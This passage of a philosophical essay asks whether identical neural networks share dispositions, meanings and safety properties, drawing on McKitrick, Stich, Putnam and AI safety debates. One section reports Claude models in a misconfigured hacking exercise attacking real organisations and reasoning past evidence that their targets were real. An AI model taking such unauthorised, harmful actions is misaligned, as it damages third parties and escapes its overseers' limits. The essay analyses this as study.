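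- People make mistakes. If Don would answer 5 through carelessness, then he is disposed to answer 5, and his dispositions would make him a follower of quus.
- A rule concerns what someone ought to answer, and a disposition concerns only what they would answer.
- Addition covers all numbers, and some are so large that nobody could live long enough to add them.

Martin and John Heil reply that Kripke relies on the simple conditional analysis. Suppose someone is asked to add 189 and 277 and answers 456 instead of 466. On the simple analysis, this person was disposed to say 456 and not disposed to say 466. Once we allow for finks and masks, the person may have been disposed to say 466 all along, but something prevented the correct answer. For example, a sudden noise might have made them forget to carry a digit.

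Handfield and Bird accept this for noises but not for most human errors. People forget to carry even in silence, and nobody can hold very long numbers in mind. These causes of error are internal, and many are permanent. They think a permanent internal mask removes a disposition. If they are right, nobody is disposed to add all numbers correctly. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a temporary internal condition such as drunkenness might leave the disposition in place.

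Handfield and Bird then suppose that Lewis is right and that someone can have opposite dispositions. The person who answers 456 would then be disposed to give both that answer and the correct one. One disposition fits addition and the other fits some bent rule, so we need a reason to say that the one that fits addition determines which rule the person follows. They call this the privileging problem.

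One possible solution is to say that a pocket calculator's processor follows the rule for addition, and that its display and memory merely limit the length of the numbers it can add. Handfield and Bird reply that we then need a reason to single out the processor rather than, say, the processor together with the memory. Besides, a processor without memory may only be able to add single digits, which hardly looks like following the rule for all numbers. They think the privileging problem may have a solution, but that nobody defending the dispositional account has yet supplied one.

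The same question arises for a network that adds most numbers correctly but answers 189 plus 277 with 456. Its weights, program and input determine this answer, but they may not determine whether the network follows the rule for addition and has made a mistake, or follows a different rule and has applied it correctly. If we call the answer a mistake because the developers trained the network to add, we are relying on a fact extrinsic to the network. An exact copy that arose by chance would give the same answer without having been trained at all.

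## Whether some dispositions depend on surroundings

Premise 2 relies on Lewis's principle that duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. Many philosophers have accepted this, but Jennifer McKitrick challenged it in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). She argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them when only its surroundings change. If she is right, two identical networks could have different dispositions because they are connected to different things.

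### McKitrick's marks and cases

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, her doctoral thesis, gives four marks of a disposition, and the 2003 paper uses them again. Fragility has all four:

1. It has a characteristic response, which is breaking.
2. Certain circumstances typically bring the response about, such as a blow.
3. A certain counterfactual is typically true of things that have it. A fragile glass would break if something struck it.
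4. People can name it with a phrase that begins "the disposition to", in this case "the disposition to break when struck".

A property with enough of these marks is probably a disposition, and none of the marks requires the property to be intrinsic. McKitrick argues that the origin of the word "disposition" doesn't show that dispositions must be intrinsic either. The word comes from the Latin *ponere*, to place, and so might refer to the arrangement of a thing's parts, but "terrific" and "terrible" also share a root and now mean very different things.

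Her main cases have the marks, but exact duplicates can differ in them:

- **A key** is disposed to open a particular door. The example is Sydney Shoemaker's. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key keeps its shape and hardness but no longer opens that door.
- **Weight** disposes an object to press down on a scale. The same object presses less on the Moon.
- **A city** is vulnerable if an attack would harm it. Suppose someone builds a defence system outside the city that shoots down every approaching bomber. Nothing in the city has changed, but an air raid would no longer harm it.
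- **Saturn** is visible, or disposed to be seen when someone looks at it. It stops being visible from a town when thick cloud covers the sky, though the planet itself is the same as before.

A neural network, like the key, can have a disposition that depends on its surroundings. The two-neuron network outputs 9 when it receives 9. If someone connects it to an alarm that rings for any number above 8, the network is disposed to set off the alarm when it receives 9. If someone then resets the alarm to ring only above 12, the network loses this disposition, though its weights are unchanged and it still outputs 9 when it receives 9.

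### Three objections

McKitrick rejects three objections. One is that such dispositions only seem extrinsic because we describe them by mentioning other things. McKitrick agrees that descriptions can mislead like this. "Jennifer's favourite property" mentions a person, but if that property is roundness, whether a ball has it doesn't depend on Jennifer. An old house may be fragile compared with other houses but not compared with wine glasses, yet once we choose the comparison, its fragility may depend only on the house itself. A sleeping drug works only if someone swallows it, but it has the disposition to cause sleep while it is still in the bottle.

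McKitrick's test is to specify the property and then ask whether a thing could lose it without changing internally. The ball can't lose its roundness this way, but the key can lose its disposition to open that door. The test does not always give a clear answer. Cyanide is poisonous to humans even on a planet whose inhabitants eat it safely. But suppose someone altered all humans' genes so that cyanide no longer harmed them. McKitrick thinks that being poisonous to humans might turn out to be extrinsic after all.

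Another objection is that an underlying intrinsic disposition is enough to explain these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, George Molnar held that the key is disposed only to open locks of a certain type, and it keeps that disposition when the locksmith changes the lock. Similarly, one could replace an object's weight with its disposition to press on a scale in gravity of a given strength. But an intrinsic disposition doesn't rule out an extrinsic one. The key can open locks of that type both before and after the change, but it can open the door only before it, so these are two different dispositions.

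The philosopher Barbara Vetter offers a way to accept both. As Koslicki describes her view in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, the key and the door together have an intrinsic potentiality for the key to open the door, and the key's own extrinsic potentiality depends on this joint one. Changing the lock changes the pair's intrinsic properties without changing the key's. According to a handout on Vetter's book from the Oxford project Metaphysics of Entanglement, other cases are harder because it is not obvious which outside objects share the joint potentiality. For a person's recognisability, they might include everyone who has seen a photograph of that person.

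The last objection is that extrinsic dispositions are not natural properties in Lewis's sense. Being able to open one particular door does not seem to make things resemble each other in any important way, and Shoemaker himself denied that it is a genuine property. However, this standard might also exclude fragility, since wine glasses and eggshells are both fragile but have different structures. A principle that covered only natural dispositions would also be weaker than Lewis's, which covers all dispositions.

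The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle is false. It also reports Sungho Choi's argument that Lewis can therefore no longer use the principle to support his view of finks. Lewis could perhaps claim only that fragility is intrinsic. That would be enough for the sorcerer's glass, and none of McKitrick's cases contradicts it.

### Park's reply

*Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) argues that all dispositions are intrinsic and proposes a different definition of a disposition. On this definition, an object has a disposition if and only if, under a certain condition, it and another object would interact in a certain way that changed both. When a hammer hits a glass, for example, the glass breaks and the hammer gets a few scratches.

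Park argues that on this definition the key never loses its disposition, because it would still open the door if someone put the old lock back. But any key would open any door if someone fitted the right lock, so by the same reasoning every key would be disposed to open every door. Park also points out that the city would be vulnerable if someone destroyed its defences. McKitrick can agree, since this doesn't show that the city is vulnerable while its defences are working.

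Park, by contrast, denies that Saturn's visibility is a disposition. On Park's definition, a disposition requires an interaction in which both things change, and seeing Saturn changes the astronomer but not Saturn. This rules out the example only for people who accept that definition.

A stronger criticism is that extrinsic dispositions don't explain anything. The key's shape and the arrangement of pins in the lock explain why the door opens, and saying that the key was disposed to open it adds nothing. Park also says that McKitrick considers extrinsic dispositions causally inert, but in the passage Park quotes, McKitrick says only that one common defence of dispositions' causal power, which identifies them with intrinsic properties, doesn't work for extrinsic ones. In her thesis, McKitrick argues that dispositions can be causes and says that philosophers still need to explain how extrinsic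 ones could be.

Finally, Park imagines a glass alone in the universe. It seems fragile, since it could be an exact copy of a fragile glass here. Park thinks McKitrick's marks cannot imply that it is fragile, because nothing there could strike it. But the marks concern the kind of event that typically breaks such things, and McKitrick allows that a fragile glass may never break. She also claims only that some dispositions are extrinsic, so she can accept that fragility is intrinsic.

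### Intrinsic causes of extrinsic dispositions

Even if the key's disposition to open the door is extrinsic, the key's contribution to opening it may be intrinsic. Contessa (2010), in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?*, separates two claims that philosophers often conflate: that all dispositions are intrinsic, and that all their causal bases are. Contessa thinks the first is false but the second may be true. The key's shape, for example, is intrinsic and helps to turn the lock, even though the key can lose its disposition to open the door while keeping its shape.

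In an online exchange about the paper, a reader suggested that the basis might be "having a shape that matches whatever lock is on the door", which is extrinsic. Contessa replied that this is only an indirect way of describing the shape. Someone with a mass of 70 kg may have the same mass as a friend, but that doesn't give them a second property besides their mass.

Whether Contessa is right depends partly on what counts as a causal basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, which requires the basis and the stimulus together to be enough to cause the response. The key's shape and the turn of a hand are not enough if the lock might be the wrong type, so Contessa needs a looser definition, on which the basis only has to contribute. Lewis's reformed analysis is looser in this way because it allows for causes outside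 the thing that has the disposition.

Contessa's distinction also helps with an older dispute. Hoffman's *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?* defends the claim that a physical object with a disposition must have some intrinsic characteristic that gives it that disposition. J. L. Mackie had objected that two objects could match in all their intrinsic properties and still have different dispositions. If Contessa is right, such a pair need not refute the claim about bases. Two identical keys differ in whether they are disposed to open their doors if only one has its lock in place, but the same shape is the basis of whatever each can do.

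A network's weights and program could therefore be all it contributes to what happens in every setting, even if some of its dispositions depend on the setting.

### Moving the surroundings into the stimulus

There is a simple way to turn any of these dispositions into an intrinsic one. Write the response as

r = f(N, s, e)

where N is what the thing is like inside, s is the stimulus and e is the surroundings. We keep the laws of nature fixed and leave chance aside. For the key, s is somebody turning it in the door and e includes the type of lock, which we can call K. Two descriptions then give different results:

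1. "Disposed to open this door when turned" leaves e out of the stimulus. The key has this disposition while the door has a K lock and loses it when the locksmith fits another type.
2. "Disposed to open this door when turned while the door has a K lock" includes the relevant part of e. The key has this disposition both before and after the change, because what would happen in the described situation depends only on the key.

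The defended city can be disposed to suffer harm when attacked without its defences, and the network can be disposed to set off an alarm when it receives 9 and the alarm is set below 9. The previous section described a similar proposal by Hájek for finks.

Contessa agrees that this method works for any extrinsic disposition, but doesn't see it as a threat to them. The method gives us a second disposition to talk about, but it doesn't make "this key is disposed to open this door" false, and the truth of that claim still depends on the lock.

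The method also works in reverse. A glass disposed to break when a hammer hits it is also disposed to break when Anna swings her arm, as long as she is standing beside it with a hammer. Leaving part of the stimulus out of the description turns an intrinsic disposition into an extrinsic one, which the glass loses when Anna walks away.

Counting the surroundings as part of the stimulus mostly restates the dispute in different terms. Both sides agree about which doors would open in which situations, but they disagree about whether the shorter description names a disposition in its own right. Ordinary speech suggests that it does, since people call a city vulnerable without describing every possible defence. McKitrick's cases refute Lewis's principle if it covers these ordinary descriptions. Restricting the principle to descriptions that include all the relevant surroundings makes it much harder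 to refute, but also much less informative about any particular situation.

The argument that weights and activations fix a network's counterfactual behaviour needs only the safer version, because it is about what the network outputs for an exact input when nothing interferes. The alarm setting doesn't affect that output, and any surroundings that do affect it, such as other requests in a server's batch, already count as part of the input. McKitrick can therefore be right about keys and cities while identical networks still give identical outputs for the same input. But her cases show that the conclusion may not extend to what happens after the output leaves the network.

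### Whether safety is a property of a model

AI researchers have had a similar dispute about safety. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety by looking at a model alone. They were writing mainly about misuse.

The main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model never sees. A marketer and a criminal could ask for the same email in the same words, so a model that always refused the criminal would also have to refuse the marketer.

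Two copies of a model given the same input would write the same email, apart from differences caused by random draws or batch effects. If one user is a criminal and the other sells shoes, the email can help the first commit a crime and the second make a sale, so the model and its input together do not determine the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern with biological weapons and disinformation. They argue that most questions from someone making a biological weapon would concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering help to be sure of not assisting. They also cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

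The argument is weaker when users reveal their purpose, because a model can then consider it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that misuse is easier to detect from an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than from each request separately. Giving the model that history would make some of the surroundings part of its input. A careful criminal could still spread the requests over several accounts.

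They allow exceptions for content that is a problem whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person in the image consented. Copyright is not a clear exception if the test is whether exact copies of a model must share the property. Two such copies can output the same novel, one before its copyright expires and one after, and only the earlier output might break the law.

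O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, which argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model itself. Other improvements belong in the surrounding system or the conditions of use, and choosing between them takes judgement, not a blanket rule. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models has some use, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

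The disagreement is partly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a model alone settles how safe it is, and O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make it safer. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second. Thicker walls would make McKitrick's city less vulnerable, even though its vulnerability also depends on defences outside it. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of biology is less useful to someone making a biological weapon in almost any setting. But even a network that outputs 0 for every input could be dangerous if someone connected it to a valve that releases gas when it receives a 0.

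### The debate in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that harm depends on the setting. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a consensus on this point. One of its examples is that a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety tests that examine a model's answers without considering who is using it and why.

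Opinions still differ on where to intervene. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) argues most strongly against relying on the model. It treats safety as a property of the surrounding workflow and recommends fixed controls outside the model. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) is closer to O'Keefe. It recommends combining controls on the training data, on the weights or activations, and on the running system's inputs, outputs and actions, because each kind fails in different ways.

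Some evidence about "deployment" concerns differences in input, so it doesn't bear on whether duplicate networks respond alike to the same input. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on multiple-choice radiology questions. Conditions of use, such as whether a model was given reliable evidence or none, explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than model family did. The result may exaggerate what users could achieve in practice, because the people who wrote the reliable evidence knew the correct answers.

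*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes tests that gave 12 models a choice of actions, then added a short update that changed which action was best. For every model, failures to adapt were more common on safety questions than on common-sense ones, by an average of 17.4 percentage points. Even when the input includes the relevant surroundings, then, a model may not use them properly. In another set of 24 scenarios, in which the consequences of an action changed, standard filters that checked only the action caught none of the problems, while a checker that also considered the situation caught all 24. The set is small, but it shows why a list of forbidden actions can fail when the danger lies in the circumstances.

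People also disagree about what "the model" includes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in it was only the language model or also included its tools, long-term memory and filters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a product's owner may have no control over an outside company's updates to the product's language model. After an update, the owner's safety case may no longer describe the current system.

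*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that a model with fixed weights does only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, but a model connected to external memory can in principle carry out any computation. The paper concludes that nobody can decide or guarantee the safety of such a combination after it has been built, because of the tools and the loop that lets the model use them repeatedly. Vetter's joint potentialities fit this case well, because the model and its tools together can do things the model cannot do alone.

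### Which properties exact copies must share

We can sort claims about a model by whether they could be true of the model but false of an exact copy in other surroundings. In the table, we assume that the copies use the same arithmetic and that any random draws and batch effects are part of the input.

| Claim about a model | Must exact copies share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs a refusal for this exact input | Yes | The weights, program and input fix the output |
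| It refuses this user's request | No | Other software may add instructions to the request |
| It refuses dangerous requests | No | Events outside the model can make a request dangerous |
| It outputs a certain novel for some input | Yes | The same input brings out the same text |
| It is dangerous | No | Harm depends on who uses the model and what it controls |
| It would cause harm in one fully described setting | Yes | The description includes the surroundings |

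Whether a model "refuses dangerous requests" depends on which requests are dangerous as well as on the model's outputs. A question about how an electronic lock works may be harmless until someone discovers that the answer lets anybody open the lock. If the model answers the question both before and after the discovery, the claim that it refuses dangerous requests may become false even though its responses haven't changed.

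The danger of releasing a model can also change while the model stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. A model's marginal risk can fall when another company releases an equally capable one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends that decisions about releasing weights take current conditions into account.

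The last row of the table makes danger intrinsic, just as naming the lock did for the key. Engineers do something similar when they assess a part without knowing which product it will go into. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric car motor. A manufacturer might put one motor on each wheel, one on each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors at the back only, and the assessors have to analyse every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a car motor.

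## Whether the same output counts as the same behaviour

Premise 4 of the argument for yes counts only the output as behaviour. That seems wrong when one copy of a network cools a room by outputting 5 to a thermostat and another gives a patient a drug by outputting 5 to a drug pump.

A narrow description of behaviour includes only the output, as in "it output 5". A wide description also includes what the output does or refers to in the world, as in "it gave the patient 5 units". Premise 4 holds for narrow descriptions but fails for many wide ones. McKitrick's example of the key shows that a thing's effects can depend on its surroundings. If an output's meaning also depends on the network's surroundings, nobody can learn everything the network believes or wants by looking only inside it.

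### The replica and the car

Philosophers first had this argument about people. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) imagines a technology that can build an atom-for-atom replica of a living person. If a replica took someone's place on the morning they were going to sell a car, it would sign the papers and hand over the keys exactly as the original would have, but it couldn't sell the car because it wouldn't own it.

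The car comes from later versions of the argument, which philosophers call the replacement argument. Stich's cases in 1978 concern beliefs, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Psychology should explain behaviour using only properties that a person shares with every exact replica.
2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they are not the same belief.
3. A person can have a true belief where a replica has a false one.

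So psychology should not use beliefs like these to explain behaviour.

Stich calls the first premise the principle of psychological autonomy. It excludes a person's history and surroundings, except for the traces they have left inside the person. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. If Jones learned this from someone who was only guessing, Jones believes it but does not know it, yet writes the same answer as someone who does. Stich concludes that the belief helps explain the answer, but the difference between belief and knowledge does not.

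For the third premise, Stich gives the example of believing that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him made a moment ago would also say "Yes, I have" if someone asked, but it has never tasted any wine. In another case, someone is frozen in the twentieth century and thawed in Iceland a century or two later, with every atom unchanged. This person still believes it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby.

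Stich aimed to weaken a common reason for expecting a science of beliefs and desires, but did not claim to have proved that beliefs never explain actions. We say that Jones ran to the phone because Jones believed a lottery ticket had won, and we expect psychology to find laws behind such explanations. If Stich's argument works, there can be no such laws for a large class of beliefs.

Like the frozen traveller, a language model could be stored for ten years and then run again on the question "Who is the prime minister?" With the same arithmetic and no random draws, it would print the same name as before. Its narrow behaviour would be the same both times, but "it answered correctly" might be true only the first time.

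### Replies to Stich

Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, sorts the replies by which premise they reject. Tyler Burge rejects the first, arguing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, that scientists usually identify a thing's causal powers relative to its normal environment. A heart and an organ for pumping waste would be different kinds of organ even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. *Narrow Content and Wide Psychology* rejects the idea that behaviour is mere bodily movement. It counts the mental states that cause a movement as part of the behaviour and identifies those states by what they are about, so the seller and the replica may behave differently even when their hands move in the same way.

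Other critics reject the second premise, and Stich concedes part of their case in his 1978 paper. If Jones and Smith each believe they will win the next presidential election, we can say they have the same belief, even though at most one of them is right, or that they have different beliefs. Since ordinary judgement supports both descriptions, Stich limits the argument to theories that treat belief as a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way.

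Jerry Fodor accepted both premises but introduced a second notion of content. Narrow content is what a belief represents purely because of the believer's internal state, so duplicates must share it. Wide content can also depend on the surroundings. Fodor argued that beliefs cause behaviour through their content and that causal powers are intrinsic. An astronaut on the Moon may lift a weight that someone on Earth cannot, but that doesn't make the astronaut stronger, because their strength should be compared in the same place. Stich doubts that narrow content would help psychologists much, because many of their generalisations could not be stated in terms of it. In the 1978 paper, he also questions whether the state that duplicates share is a belief at all, if it is not about anything in particular and is neither true nor false.

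*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) argues that psychologists can give a wide description of what they want to explain and still explain it with states that they identify narrowly. This seems the best way to treat the thermostat and the pump. The weights, the program and the input explain why each copy output 5, and the wiring explains why 5 was a temperature in the thermostat and a dose in the pump. Someone investigating an overdose would need both explanations.

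Premise 4 is therefore acceptable if "behaviour" has its narrow sense throughout. The argument then shows that identical networks would give the same outputs. To conclude that they would also sell the same cars or make the same true statements, we would have to add the premise that their surroundings match in the relevant ways.

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment is the best-known argument that meaning depends on surroundings. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knows the chemical structure of water. A distant planet, Twin Earth, is an exact copy of Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different structure, XYZ. People there call it "water", and nobody in 1750 could tell it from H2O. Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet".

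Putnam argues that Oscar is talking about H2O and his twin about XYZ, which the twin has drunk and washed in all his life. Since the two are the same inside, nothing inside them can determine what their words refer to. Other philosophers extended the conclusion from words to beliefs. Human bodies consist largely of water, so the twin could not be a duplicate, but Putnam's other cases, such as one in which aluminium and molybdenum change places, avoid this flaw.

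In Burge's version, the difference is social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes Larry, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. But if Larry had been exactly the same inside and had lived among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, his sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh" would have expressed a different, true belief.

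Externalism is the view that what people think depends partly on things outside them, though the thoughts themselves can still be in the head. Donald Davidson compares this to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. An identical burn caused by a lamp would not be sunburn.

Some philosophers reject the lesson of these cases. Tim Crane says that Larry has the same concept in both communities because his dispositions are the same, and that this concept was never the doctors' concept of arthritis. Gabriel Segal points out that people once reasoned about phlogiston, which does not exist. Their concept of it still guided what they did, so perhaps the concepts that explain our actions never depend on our surroundings.

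A pair of language models fits Putnam's case better than a pair of people does. Suppose engineers on each planet train a network on everything written there before 1750, and the two collections match letter for letter. If the engineers also use the same starting weights, procedure and arithmetic, the finished networks are identical. Both will continue "Water is" with "wet" and agree on every other input. By Putnam's reasoning, one network's sentence is about H2O and the other's is about XYZ. Crane's reasoning suggests that the networks have the same concepts if they have any.

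Whether a network's words mean anything is also disputed. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) discusses another of Putnam's examples, an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about Nero. The ant has said nothing about Nero. Grindrod argues that language models are different because they use words from an existing language, and that their words can be meaningful even if the models have no mental states. If that is right, the two networks' words get different meanings from the people whose texts each network learned from. A third copy, whose weights came from a random number generator, would print the same sentences, but they might be more like the ant's trail because the copy was never trained.

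### What a credit score is about

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI systems. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with 10 layers of 128 neurons and the weight of each of about 150,000 connections, but nothing in the diagram answers her question.

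The bank then explains that programmers gave SmartCredit millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted its weights until its outputs came close to the assessors' scores. With other data, the same starting program could have learned to judge people's politics or taste in films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history. They call their theory "de-anthropocentrized externalism" because they think existing externalist theories rely too much on features peculiar to humans and need to be made more abstract before they can apply to machines.

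The story alone does not show that identical networks can differ in meaning, since training on film preferences would have produced different weights. But identical networks with different meanings could arise by coincidence. SmartCredit receives each person as a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. A hospital's patient records, once turned into numbers, could happen to match the bank's files exactly, with doctors' scores for heart disease risk matching the credit scores. The same training would then produce the same weights, but an output of 550 would be a credit score at the bank and a heart disease risk score at the hospital.

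If Cappelen and Dever are right, someone who had only the hospital's weights could work out how the output depends on every number in the list without discovering that the output had anything to do with hearts. The same would apply to goals. Inspection might show that a network chooses whichever action it predicts will raise a certain number, but not whether that number is a bank balance or a score in a game. Grindrod cautions that externalism makes outside facts part of what determines meaning but does not make the internals irrelevant.

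### A board inside a network

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give more weight to a model's internal states. They hypothesise that a language model's activations refer to things and can be true or false. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that an internal state carries information about the world, helps to cause the system's behaviour, takes part in recognisable reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and comes from a process of selection such as evolution or training.

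Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that a team led by Kenneth Li trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model was given no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program that uses the model's activations to predict whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or blank. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

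The probe could have decoded the board from information that the model never used. Researchers can test this by changing the activations that the probe relies on, so that they correspond to a white disc instead of a black one, and seeing whether the model's next move changes to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein take such experiments as strong evidence that a model uses the representation.

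That evidence concerns what happens inside the model, so an exact copy would give the same results. But the researchers needed real Othello boards to compare with the activations before they could train the probe. Suppose people elsewhere played a farming game whose written moves happened to match Othello's, with wheat and barley in place of black and white. A network trained on their records could be identical to Othello-GPT, and the same probe would work on it, but its users would read the result as a map of crops. Only the condition about selection, and perhaps the one about information, could favour one reading over the other, because both depend on facts outside the network. So even on Goldstein and Levinstein's view, internals can provide good evidence that a network represents something, but they don't always determine what it represents.

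They are more cautious about goals. Having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and it is not clear that a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. If the argument for yes is right, the network's internals fix how stable its outputs would be across different prompts, even if no one can work out how stable that is.

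### An exercise that was not an exercise

In 2026, the difference between narrow and wide descriptions had practical consequences. Anthropic tests its Claude models with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

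A command sent to a simulated machine as part of an exercise could be part of a break-in if a real company's machine received it. Described narrowly, the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. The difference does not come from the weights or activations, so a perfect record of the model's internals during the run would not by itself show whether anyone was harmed.

Names raise the same problem. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model's written reasoning described the company as real but treated it as part of the task. In a properly isolated test, the same sentence about attacking the target would not have referred to any real company.

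The models' inputs differed from those of a real exercise, so it does not follow that they did what they would have done in one and were simply unlucky in their surroundings. A model working on such a task receives a reply to each command, and every reply becomes part of its next input. The instructions were the same as in an isolated test, but the replies came from the real internet and contained signs of it, such as genuine security certificates. A simulation would have given the models the same inputs only if it had reproduced every reply to the last character.

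Anthropic tested whether the models could recognise these signs. It showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the replies from that model's own run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated a reply as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of its actions as belonging to the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27%. An internal research model showed a smaller gap, with 66% of the evidence judged real in isolation and 31% during the run.

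The fresh copies had the same weights as the model in the incident, so the weights alone cannot explain the gap. The input was different, because during the run each reply came at the end of a long record that began by stating that everything was simulated. Anthropic calls the result biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also judged the models reckless and their behaviour misaligned.

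In further tests, Anthropic changed the evidence and ran the model again from the same point. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

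These results are facts about narrow behaviour. An exact copy would respond just as little to signs that the system is real, even in a laboratory where it could harm no one. The internals, together with the input and any random draws, therefore determine whether the model would stop when the replies indicate that a command is a break-in, though they do not determine whether the command actually is one.

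The models' beliefs are harder to determine. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, tools that translate activations into text gave some sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false descriptions.

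Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems, because this time the environment was in fact simulated.

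## Why behaviour that is fixed can still be hard to compute from the weights

Even if a network's internals fix its outputs, how hard those outputs are to work out depends on the question. A computer can quickly find the output for one input. Proving something about all possible inputs can take too long to be practical, even for a small network. Estimating how often a certain output occurs is usually easy, but takes a great deal of computation when the output is rare.

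### One input and every input

A computer finds the output for a given input by running the network. If every layer has n neurons and each neuron takes in all n numbers from the layer before, a layer needs about n² multiplications. A network with n = 256 and five sets of weights needs 5 × 256² = 327,680, which takes an ordinary laptop about a thousandth of a second. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

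Running a network on every possible input would take too long. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts that are ten tokens long. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 10³⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, we can prove that the output of the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 10) never exceeds 10 by checking three cases, based on which neurons are on (above 0). When both are off, the output is 0. When only the first is on, the output is x, which is at most 10. When both are on, x is above 10 and the output is 60 − 5x, which is below 10.

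The second neuron can't be on while the first is off, so these cases cover every input. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them never occur, and software can often rule out large groups at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

There may be no fast method for answering some questions about a network's behaviour from its weights. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within certain limits gives a ReLU network an output within certain other limits. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because running the network once on a proposed input shows whether it is a solution. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would lead to a fast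 method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

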